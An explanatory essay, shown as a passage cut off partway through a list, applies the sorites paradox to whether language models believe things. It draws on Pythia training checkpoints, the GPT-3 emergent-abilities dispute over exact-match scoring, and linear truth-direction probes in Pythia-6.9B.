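# Scaled families of language models as a sorites series for belief

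## The sorites argument for belief and the models it uses

The sorites paradox is a puzzle about words with unclear boundaries, such as "heap", "bald" and "old". One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not make a heap, then two do not, and if two do not, then three do not. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap, although no single step looks wrong. The name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for heap, and historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC.

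"Believes" appears to be a word of this sort, and language models offer a new way to examine it. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built around one. Before training, the program outputs gibberish, and nobody would say it believes anything. The most capable models answer questions, give reasons and correct their mistakes, and some philosophers hold that they have beliefs. Researchers have saved and released thousands of models between these extremes, differing in size or amount of training. A philosopher can line these up like piles of wheat and ask where belief begins. Experimenters can also test them to find out whether the abilities that go with belief arrive gradually or all at once.

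### The argument, forwards and backwards

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), a sorites argument must meet three conditions. First, it needs a finite row of cases, called a sorites series, ordered along a dimension that decides whether a word applies, as height decides whether "tall" applies. Second, neighbours in the row must differ only slightly, or so little that nobody can tell them apart. Third, the word must be true of the case at one end and false of the case at the other. The argument depends mostly on the small difference between neighbours, which supports what the philosopher Crispin Wright called tolerance, the principle that if a vague word applies to one of two such neighbours, it applies equally to the other.

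Training supplies a row of this kind, because it changes a model in a long succession of small steps, each of which slightly adjusts the numbers inside the program. Let M(0) be the network before any training, M(1) the same network after one step, and M(N) the finished model after N steps. The argument then runs:

1. M(0) believes nothing.
2. For every n, if M(n) believes nothing, then M(n+1) believes nothing.
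3. Therefore M(N) believes nothing.

The reason for premise 1 is that M(0) consists of random numbers. The reason for premise 2, the tolerance premise, is that M(n) and M(n+1) will usually answer almost every question alike, so it seems arbitrary to credit one with an opinion about the world and deny the other any opinion at all. The conclusion follows by mathematical induction. We can also reach it by writing premise 2 as N separate conditionals ("if M(0) believes nothing, then M(1) believes nothing", and so on) and applying modus ponens, the rule that leads from "A" and "if A then B" to "B", N times. In the best-documented series of models, N is 143,000.

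The same reasoning works in the other direction. Suppose that the finished model believes something, and that undoing one training step never leaves a model that believes something with no beliefs at all. Then M(N−1) believes something, so M(N−2) does too, and after 143,000 repetitions we conclude that a network with random weights believes something. Together, the two arguments seem to show both that none of the models believes anything and that all of them do.

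Keeping premise 1 and denying the conclusion also has a consequence that is hard to accept. If M(0) believes nothing and M(N) believes something, then some model must be the first in the series to believe something, and a single training step on a particular batch of text must have made the difference. The difficulty comes from borderline cases, where the word "believes" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when everyone knows all the relevant facts. Theories of vagueness disagree about whether these cases contain a sharp boundary that we can't detect or no sharp boundary at all.

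Philosophers had already built a different kind of sorites for belief. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, argues that our talk of belief is vague, and constructs a series by gradually lowering one person's confidence in one proposition until the person no longer counts as believing it. The person remains a believer throughout and loses only that belief, whereas in the series of models it is an open question whether there is a believer at all. To be a believer is to believe at least one proposition, so if no proposition has a sharp point at which a model comes to believe it, there is little reason to expect a sharp point at which the model becomes a believer.

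Keefe adds that belief may depend on more than degree of confidence, just as being a heap depends on how the grains are arranged as well as on how many there are. Keefe borrows an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a man slowly forgets the surname of a college neighbour over thirty years. In the middle years he can sometimes retrieve the name but usually cannot, and falling confidence describes his condition poorly. The number of training steps resembles a count of grains that ignores their arrangement. Nobody thinks belief consists in having undergone 80,000 steps, so the steps can order the series only to the extent that they bring with them whatever belief does consist in, and there are several accounts of what that is.

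### Accounts of belief, and three capacities to test

On the representational account, whose core ideas the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) treats as the majority view, to believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites is to have an internal representation with that content, available for drawing inferences and for planning. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in a language of thought, while Fred Dretske took them to be states of systems whose function is to track features of the world. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-poor water, and in Dretske's sense the magnets represent a direction. The bacteria have no beliefs, though, because belief requires many such systems, joined together, shaped partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour. Dretske regarded the question of how many systems are needed, and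 how richly joined they must be, as a dispute about where to draw the boundary of a term. A representationalist can therefore accept that "belief" has borderline cases without giving up anything important.

Dispositional accounts explain belief in terms of what a subject is prone to do. Someone who believes that it is raining will tend to say so if asked, to be surprised by dry pavements, and to accept what follows from it. Liberal versions count private reactions as well as outward ones. A subject can have some of these dispositions and lack others. Schwitzgebel concludes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* that "believe" is a vague predicate with in-between cases. In such cases, a careful speaker describes the mixture of dispositions rather than attributing or denying the belief.

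Interpretationists, most prominently Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs if an observer can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational believer.

These accounts direct attention to three capacities that experimenters can measure in a language model:

- *Consistency*: the model gives compatible answers when someone asks about the same matter in different words or draws out the implications of an earlier answer. Dispositional and interpretationist accounts lean on this, since scattered answers form no stable pattern and predict nothing.
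- *World representation*: the model's internal states carry information about how things are, e.g. where cities lie or which statements are true. This is the capacity that matters most to a representationalist.
- *Belief revision*: the model changes its answers in response to good evidence and keeps them in the face of bad evidence. Some philosophers hold that nothing without a capacity for rational updating has beliefs at all.

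The capacities overlap. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) describes a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which conflicts with its belief about Oslo. Dies and colleagues measured the stability of each belief as the share of the other statements the model did not reject that it could take as given without losing the belief. They tested twelve models in three subject areas. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and area, the less stable beliefs shifted more when a user challenged them in conversation, even after matching for how strongly the model initially held each belief. So a failure of consistency can show up later as a failure of revision, and a model may improve in one capacity while still being limited by another.

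### How training works and how researchers look inside

A language model has a fixed design and many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. Engineers split the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average error in these predictions. The lower the probability the model gave the actual next token, the larger the error. An optimisation procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly in a direction that should reduce the loss. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

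Researchers can save a copy of the parameters, called a checkpoint, at any point in training. The training program sets the starting values of the parameters and shuffles the text into batches at random, and a number called the seed fixes these random choices. Two runs with the same design and text but different seeds produce models of the same size with different histories. A model family is a set of models of different sizes whose makers keep the construction and training as similar as they can.

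Researchers often use probes to find out what a network represents. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to read some property of a sentence from the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing that sentence. Dies and colleagues trained probes to sort statements into true, false and neither, and took the three results as signs of belief, disbelief and suspended judgment. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. An unconstrained probe can also learn to match labels even to the activations of a random network, and would then suggest a capacity the network doesn't have. An untrained network is therefore a good baseline, and a probe's score on a trained model is meaningful to the extent that it exceeds the score on random weights.

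Researchers often score probes and other classifiers by AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't require a cut-off between "true" and "false", which makes it useful in a study of where cut-offs belong. The concordance index extends AUC from yes-or-no outcomes to any outcomes that can be put in order.

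### Pythia and PolyPythias

Commercial developers seldom release the intermediate stages of their models. The main exception relevant here is Pythia, a family of models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built to study how language models change with training and size. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the suite has since grown to ten, starting at 14 million. Every model was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the eight original sizes received the data in exactly the same order. Each training step covers 2,097,152 tokens, and the full run covers about 300 billion. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: the untrained network, the network after steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and the network every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000.

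The Pythia models can thus be arranged in a series by size or by training time. Size is the more familiar choice. Biderman and colleagues recommend measuring it without the embeddings, the part of the network that converts tokens into numbers and back. The original eight sizes compare as follows on that measure.

| Model | Parameters without embeddings | Multiple of the next smaller model | Layers | Width |
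|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 18.9 million | – | 6 | 512 |
| 160M | 85.1 million | 4.5 | 12 | 768 |
| 410M | 302 million | 3.6 | 24 | 1,024 |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 2.7 | 16 | 2,048 |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 1.5 | 24 | 2,048 |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 2.1 | 32 | 2,560 |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 2.6 | 32 | 4,096 |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 1.8 | 36 | 5,120 |

Five of the seven gaps exceed a factor of two. The 14M and 31M models, at the bottom of the enlarged suite, also differ from their neighbours by a little more than a factor of two in total parameters. A tolerance premise for this series would have to state that if the 70M model believes nothing, then neither does a model with twice the layers and four and a half times the parameters. The two models are not similar enough to make that compelling. It is as if the argument about wheat went from ten grains to forty-five. The models' shape and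 learning rate also change along the series. The 1.0B model is twice as wide as the 410M model but has fewer layers, and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, is about eight times higher for the smallest of the eight models than for the largest. One could train models of intermediate sizes to fill the gaps, but each would need a complete training run.

Checkpoints largely remove the difficulty. The released copies from steps 0, 1 and 2 are single steps apart. Later neighbours are 1,000 steps apart, or about 0.7% of the whole run, but a researcher can narrow these gaps because Biderman and colleagues published tools that rebuild the exact sequence of training text. They retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of some runs with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, to see how the change affected gender bias. A researcher could repeat any stretch of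 training in the same way, with the text unchanged, and save a copy after every step. The gaps can be made even smaller than one step, because parameters are numbers and one can move them a tenth or a thousandth of the way from M(n) to M(n+1) and test the resulting network.

However, the available checkpoints are much more like their neighbours late in training than early on. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added runs to the suite by training models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds each. Together with the original runs, this gives ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. They then trained probes for seven linguistic tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and recognising names, and measured an angle between the probes from consecutive checkpoints. The angle ranges from 0 to 90 degrees, and a small angle means that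 the two checkpoints represent the information for a task in a similar way. It grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000 and then shrank to around 20 degrees by the end of training.

Much of the learning happens early in training. In these models, multiple-choice answers stop being random at around step 1,000, and the probes' scores climb quickly from there to step 10,000. Only ten released checkpoints cover that climb. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a sequence to repeat and tracked the probability of the correct next token. The probability stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. A jump like that might have taken one step or nine hundred, and we can't tell which from the saved checkpoints. It would be evidence against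 tolerance over saved checkpoints, but not yet against tolerance over single steps.

More training does not always increase capacity. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in every model size except 410M, and fell most in the smallest. Two of the ten 410M runs also had sudden spikes in loss. If belief depends on capacities like these, a small model might move towards the borderline and then away from it again, which cannot happen to a pile that only gains grains. The order of the checkpoints would then not match their order on the dimension that decides whether the word "belief" applies. The two orders may well match better in larger models, but PolyPythias stops at 410 million parameters, and the suite has no comparable set of repeated runs above that size.

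### Is there a believer at the top?

The first model in the series, M(0), clearly has no beliefs. Its parameters are random, so it has no learned representations or settled dispositions, and assuming that it is rational does not make its behaviour easier to predict. The same is probably true of some models after M(0), since answers remain random for roughly the first thousand steps.

Whether models at the upper end of the series have beliefs is disputed. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that a bare language model does not really know or believe anything. If someone enters "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and the model continues with "Burundi", the model has registered which word is likely to come next. Shanahan argues that this is different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. We can say that the model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia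 does, but nobody thinks that an encyclopedia believes what is printed in it. The argument relies on a general condition that something has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately on evidence from that world. A bare model cannot do this because it has only text and no external reality to check it against.

Every model in the Pythia suite is a bare model in this sense. Training steps improve its predictions but never give it vision or any other way to check whether Burundi is where the text places it. If Shanahan is right, the row has non-believers at both ends, the third condition for a sorites fails, and statement 3 of the argument is true without being paradoxical. This conclusion depends on his further claim that no mechanism inside a bare model can in itself be sensitive to truth. Probes that separate true statements from false ones are some evidence against that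 claim, but they do not refute it. Shanahan could answer that the probe has found a pattern in how people write about true and false things, and that the model still has no way to test the pattern against the world.

Two years later, in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan restated the position more gently, explaining that he meant to give advice about the use of a word, not to make a metaphysical claim. In his view, the word "belief" originally applies to cases like that of someone who goes to look whether a pot is full of water and then speaks and acts accordingly. A simple chatbot cannot go and look. Systems that take in images come somewhat closer, systems that fetch web pages or run code come closer again, and systems that control a robot come closer still, so the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens. These systems also form a graded series for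 "believes", though the gaps between them are large, since attaching a camera is a substantial change. Unlike Pythia's series, which follows models through training, this one depends on what engineers attach to a model. For Shanahan, a model trained on text is therefore still at the first stage after 143,000 training steps.

Other philosophers think the largest models come closer to having beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) draw on studies of networks' internal workings to argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each leading theory of representation. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) defend a modest practice of attributing beliefs to chatbots, arguing that belief, unlike conscious experience, is a metaphysically undemanding state. Much of their case is a reply to the argument that models' mistakes show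 they cannot think. A model that miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry" receives the word in chunks and has no direct access to its letters, so the error resembles a limit of perception and reveals little about the capacity to think. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, takes a middle course and describes the models people interact with as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs.

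Better models have not ended the disagreement. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk sixteen models out of five plain facts, among them that 2 + 2 = 4 and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They used appeals to friendship and general scepticism but offered no evidence against the facts. Eight models were available in October 2025, and the other eight were successors available in February 2026. Some of the newer models held out longer and rejected tactics that had worked on the older ones, but Sokol and colleagues still found conversations that led models to reverse or suspend these commitments. They were testing for core beliefs, which people protect even when they cannot answer a challenge to them. A model could lack core beliefs and still have ordinary ones, so the result is compatible with Goldstein and Levinstein's view, but it makes it harder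 to call even these models clear cases of belief. By contrast, Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, find that highly capable models are usefully described as holding beliefs, and weaker ones much less so.

Pythia-12B is one of the weaker models. Biderman and colleagues found that the Pythia models did about as well on standard tests as OPT and BLOOM, two earlier families of public models, and the best models of 2026 are far stronger than any of these. Pythia-12B was also trained only to predict text, whereas Grzankowski and colleagues argue for belief in dialogue agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Someone who accepts their argument could still reasonably regard Pythia-12B as a borderline case, or as having no beliefs. The Pythia family, which has the finest steps, therefore ends well short of the models that most plausibly have beliefs.

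This weakens Pythia as a complete sorites series, running from a clear case to a clear non-case, but it is no defence of the tolerance premise. The reasoning behind that premise does not depend on how capable the finished model is. If it is sound for Pythia, it is sound for every network that acquires its abilities through small adjustments, including systems with cameras, tools and a robot body whose parameters engineers keep adjusting in small steps. The argument would then show that none of these systems believes anything, without anyone examining their answers. An argument of the same form applies to people. A newly fertilised egg believes nothing, and no thousandth of a second of growth seems enough to turn a non-believer into a believer, yet adults have beliefs. So Shanahan's readers, too, have reason to reject premise 2. They may be right that Pythia-12B believes nothing, but the small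 steps do not show this, so they need his argument about evidence and the world.

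## Arithmetic in the GPT-3 family and the dispute over sudden abilities

According to the tolerance premise, neighbouring models differ too little for one to have beliefs and the other to have none. The premise would be much less plausible if the abilities that go with belief appeared suddenly between one model and the next. From 2020 onwards, researchers reported abilities that seemed to appear this way as language models grew. Others disputed whether the models had changed suddenly or the scoring method had made gradual improvement look sudden. Arithmetic is the easiest case to follow, because a sum has one right answer and both sides tested the same family of models.

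### Three-digit sums at three sizes

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which has eight sizes. The three largest have 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The arithmetic test used questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?", and only the exact answer, 1053, earned a point. In the few-shot version, the prompt began with several solved sums, so the model could learn the task without any change to its parameters.

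*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) recounts that the 6.7B model got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, the 13B model 8% and the 175B model 80%.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) named this pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays close to chance up to some size and then climbs well above it, so extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted the climb. Wei and colleagues compared this to a phase transition, such as water freezing. They collected dozens of examples from several model families. For GPT-3, they placed the emergence of three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and of the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion.

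It is not obvious that the ability begins at 13 billion parameters. The 13B model still failed on 92% of the three-digit sums, so someone who expects an adder to get most sums right would choose 175 billion instead. Someone who asks only for better than chance could choose 6.7 billion or less, since two three-digit numbers have about 1,800 possible sums and a blind guess would be right far less than 1% of the time.

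The largest GPT-3 model, with 175B parameters, is also more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, with 13B, whereas neighbouring models in the original Pythia suite differ by at most a factor of 4.5. Accuracy rose from 8% to 80% between those two GPT-3 models, but the family has no model of intermediate size to show whether the rise was steep or gentle.

Size can order the models within one family, but the parameter count at which an ability appears in GPT-3 does not carry over to other families. Wei and colleagues noted that PaLM, a Google model, beat chance with 62 billion parameters on 14 tasks where GPT-3, with 175 billion, was still close to guessing. They suggested better training data as one reason. By 2025 the threshold for simple addition had fallen much further. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports scores between 98.5% and 100% for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters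 and no special training in arithmetic.

### How exact-match scoring steepens a curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered an explanation that needs no sudden change in the models. It starts from the loss, which usually falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration they assumed a power law, in which a model with N parameters has a loss per token of (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The probability of getting one token right is therefore

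p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1 as N grows.

Now suppose that the answer to a sum has L tokens and the scorer gives a point only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of a point is p multiplied by itself L times:

accuracy ≈ p^L.

Token edit distance is a more lenient score for the same answer. It is the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, which is about L(1 − p). For a five-digit answer with one token per digit, the two scores compare as follows.

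| Probability of getting one digit right (p) | Probability of getting all five right (p⁵) | Expected number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.25 |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the model makes one fewer mistake per sum on average, but accuracy rises by only 14 percentage points. A rise from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes one mistake but adds 42 points. The slope of p⁵ is 5p⁴, so a small improvement in p raises accuracy thirteen times as much at 0.95 as at 0.5. A graph of accuracy therefore stays low across the small models and then climbs steeply, so the larger models seem to learn arithmetic suddenly, even though the number of wrong digits falls steadily throughout.

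We can also use the formula to calculate p from accuracy. If we treat a three-digit sum as three digits, the accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to values of p of about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. From 6.7 to 13 billion parameters, each doubling in size raises accuracy by about 7 points and p by about 0.22. From 13 to 175 billion, each doubling raises accuracy by about 19 points and p by about 0.13. So accuracy grows faster over the second range, while the growth in p, if anything, slows down.

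The assumption of independence is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, and the GPT-3 results show how much this matters. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists the accuracy of the 175B model on addition:

| Digits in each number | No solved examples in the prompt | Solved examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 34.2% | 80.4% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 25.5% |
| 5 | 0.65% | 9.3% |

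If p stayed at 0.93 for longer sums, the model would get about 75% of the four-digit sums and 69% of the five-digit ones right, but it got 25.5% and 9.3%. Each digit must therefore be harder to get right in a longer sum, perhaps because a mistake in carrying spoils the digits that depend on it. The power formula explains why exact-match accuracy bends upwards as models grow, but it doesn't predict the accuracy on one kind of sum from the accuracy on another.

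### Scoring the same answers twice

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked the models to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt, and scored the answers in two ways. Under exact match, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. Under token edit distance, scores for the same answers improved smoothly with model size, so the difference came from the scoring.

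Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at how many questions a test needs. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, which would make it look unable to add. When they generated more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match, and accuracy rose gradually with model size.

To see how far the explanation applied beyond arithmetic, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The emergent abilities on a hand-compiled list appeared under only 4 of its 39 preferred metrics, and two of these accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The two were exact match and multiple-choice grade, which gives a point if the correct option has the highest probability and nothing otherwise. The 92% figure would be stronger evidence with a count of how often BIG-Bench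 uses each metric, because a very common metric will account for many reported jumps whatever their cause. They avoided this problem by comparing two metrics on the same tasks. LaMDA, another Google family, jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

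Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also produced such jumps deliberately. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They defined an "ability to reconstruct" as the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, this ability appeared abruptly at a certain network size.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring can make small improvements look like emergence. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already falling among small models whose accuracy was still at chance. They considered this explanation incomplete because abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. If there are two options and the probability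 of the correct one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the grade goes from 0 to 1.

The smooth curves produced by the rescoring run through only four points, and the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26. The curves can show that a reported jump depends on the metric, but they can't rule out jumps between the tested sizes, which matters for a sorites series. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't claim to have ruled them out. They wrote that language models may well have emergent abilities and that they were disputing some of the abilities already reported. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists agreed the work left room for emergence.

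### A threshold in the loss

The most detailed reply came from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than thirty models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on twelve sets of questions against each model's loss instead of its size. The points for large and small models fell on the same curves, so a small model after long training did as well as a large model after short training if their losses were equal.

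Ranking models by loss is useful for building a series because it puts models of different sizes and checkpoints of one model in a single order. But the order holds only among models trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, since loss depends on both.

On eight of the twelve sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. One of the four was MMLU, a large exam with four options per question, on which accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss reached that threshold.

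Du and colleagues checked whether the flat stretch came from the metric by rescoring the two multiple-choice examinations with continuous measures. The probability assigned to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy, but the Brier score improved even before it. Du and colleagues argued that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge, and a calculation supports this. A model that assigns all its probability to one of four options at random has an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. If it learns only to spread its probability equally over the four options, its score falls to 0.75 without any information about which answer is correct. In their tests, the score got no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

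A continuous metric can therefore mislead in the opposite direction, by showing steady progress on a task when the model is only becoming less confident. This may partly explain why LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score, but settling that would require comparing LaMDA's scores with those of a uniform guess.

Du and colleagues found a threshold at a loss of 2.2, and performance "gradually climbs" once loss falls below it. The curve bends at that point, but two models just on either side of the bend still perform almost identically. If the threshold is real, there is a point in the series at which models start to do better than chance, which is more than Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation requires. But a tolerance premise about performance still holds, because no small step along the curve makes a large difference.

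A survey of the field, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), denies that the reported abilities disappear under better metrics. It reports discontinuities even under continuous measures on tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also criticises the emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. That score divides the total change in performance by a typical step between neighbouring models. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total change is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. A perfectly steady climb between the same end points would give 3. But 8.5 is below the threshold Schaeffer and colleagues used for emergence, so their search would have missed a jump of 70 points. This criticism applies only to that search, not to the hand-compiled list or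 the rescored GPT-3 answers.

### Examples in the prompt, and jumps within one training run

Lu and colleagues explain the appearance of new abilities differently. On their view, as Krakauer and colleagues summarise it, larger models become predictably better at learning from the examples in a prompt, and further training in following instructions adds to the effect. Abilities that look separate would then be one general ability applied to many tasks.

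GPT-3's addition scores give this view partial support. With solved examples in the prompt, the 175B model's accuracy more than doubled on three-digit sums and rose sixfold on four-digit sums. But the model also got a third of the three-digit sums right with no examples, so the examples can't have supplied the whole ability. This matters for questions about belief because a model that answers correctly only after seeing several similar answers may have picked up a pattern from the prompt. Its correct answers are then weaker evidence that it already held the information.

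Lu and colleagues' explanation also shifts the question of suddenness to learning from the prompt, which might itself begin abruptly. Baherwani and colleagues found a jump in the probability of the correct next token when Pythia models had to repeat a sequence, which suggests that a simple form of this learning does begin abruptly. That probability is continuous and concerns one token at a time, so neither a cut-off nor the power formula can have produced the jump. This is better evidence of a real transition than anything in the GPT-3 results.

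Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, also studied changes within a single training run. They trained a model of only 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked the length of its words, the variety of its vocabulary and the number of correct and incorrect words. Early in training, these measures changed together as fragments gave way to real words, while the loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong present their measures, which do not rely on a cut-off, as an answer to Schaeffer and colleagues. But the same objection still applies to the count of correct words. A five-letter word is correct only if all five characters are, so a smooth improvement in single characters would make the number of correct words rise suddenly. The objection may also partly apply to word length and vocabulary,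 since they too describe whole words.

### The dispute in late 2026

The two sides now agree on more than they did in 2023. Neither disputes the mathematics of exact match, and a steep curve of accuracy against model size is no longer good evidence of a sudden change by itself. But results like the one on repeated sequences make it hard to argue that scoring explains every jump.

Researchers still dispute whether the abilities that Wei and colleagues listed appeared suddenly. Krakauer and colleagues note that other studies have questioned how generally the smooth curves of Schaeffer and colleagues hold. The GPT-3 family has too few sizes, too widely spaced, to settle the question. Each size was also trained only once, so we can't tell whether another seed would have put the rise at a different size. Much of the research is now on changes during training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*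 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the internal mechanisms of networks, has a section on detecting transitions during training, finding the components responsible and explaining why transitions happen.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues would reserve it for cases where a system gains a new and simpler internal organisation, whether or not this happens abruptly. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise holds that emergence means a whole system can have capacities that none of its parts has, which arguments about metrics and loss thresholds do not address. Both may be right about emergence, but a sorites argument depends on the size of the steps, and a capacity that belongs only to the whole network could still develop gradually.

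### Belief as a test with many parts

The lesson about exact match applies to belief because most accounts of belief require several things at once. Suppose we count a model as believing that Madrid is the capital of Spain only if it passes twenty tests. It must give the same answer when we rephrase the question, accept what follows from the answer, reject what conflicts with it, and keep to it when a user objects without evidence. If the model passes each test with probability q, independently of the others, it passes all twenty with probability q²⁰. That is about 1% when q is 0.8, 12% when q is 0.9, 36% when q is 0.95 and 82% when q is 0.99. In a series of models whose q rises gently from 0.8 to 0.99, belief by this criterion would go from almost absent to common, with most of the rise in the last few models, even without a sudden change in the models themselves.

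The tests would probably not be independent. If a single internal state lies behind all the answers, as a representationalist would expect, a model that passes one test will tend to pass the others. In the extreme case it passes either all twenty or none, so the probability of passing all of them is q and the steepening disappears. Experimenters could check for this by multiplying the pass rates of the separate tests and comparing the product with the share of cases in which the model passes every test. If the two are close, the tests behave as if they were independent, and a late, steep rise follows from the arithmetic. If the share is much higher than the product, the answers are correlated, which is some evidence for a common state behind them.

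A demanding criterion can still be reasonable. A pupil who gets four digits out of five right has not added the numbers correctly, and exact match scores that answer as wrong, while token edit distance gives it partial credit. Similarly, someone with a dispositional view may insist that one or two of the right dispositions are too few for belief. Schaeffer and colleagues say they know of no studies of whether human judgments about models have thresholds of this kind. If our judgments about belief do, people might suddenly start to call models believers at some point along a series in which every measured capacity rises smoothly. This would be evidence about how we use the word, but not of the kind of break inside the models that could threaten the tolerance premise.

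Averaging the twenty tests instead would avoid the artificial jump but could hide a real one. If a model went from always failing one test to always passing it in a single training step, its average would rise by only five points out of a hundred.

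## A signal for truth across the training of Pythia-6.9B

If a single internal state lies behind a model's answers about a fact, researchers can look for that state directly instead of scoring the answers. Many have looked for a state that differs between true and false statements. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) followed such a signal through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose checkpoints are much more closely spaced than the model sizes in the GPT-3 family. They also built a tiny model in which a similar signal appears abruptly.

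### Truth as a direction

Each layer of Pythia-6.9B produces 4,096 activations for every token, which we can treat as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b,

where b is a constant. The weights pick out a line through the space, and the score gives a statement's position along it. If true statements mostly lie towards one end and false ones towards the other, researchers call the line a truth direction. A simple way to find one is to average the activations for many true statements, do the same for false ones, and draw the line from one average to the other. In several models, a single direction separates statements as different as "2 + 2 = 4" and "The capital city of France is Rome".

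### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

A truth direction need not be a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model's training should have given it true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it roughly respects logic and probability, extends to negations and combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
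- *Uniformity*: the same way of decoding it works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
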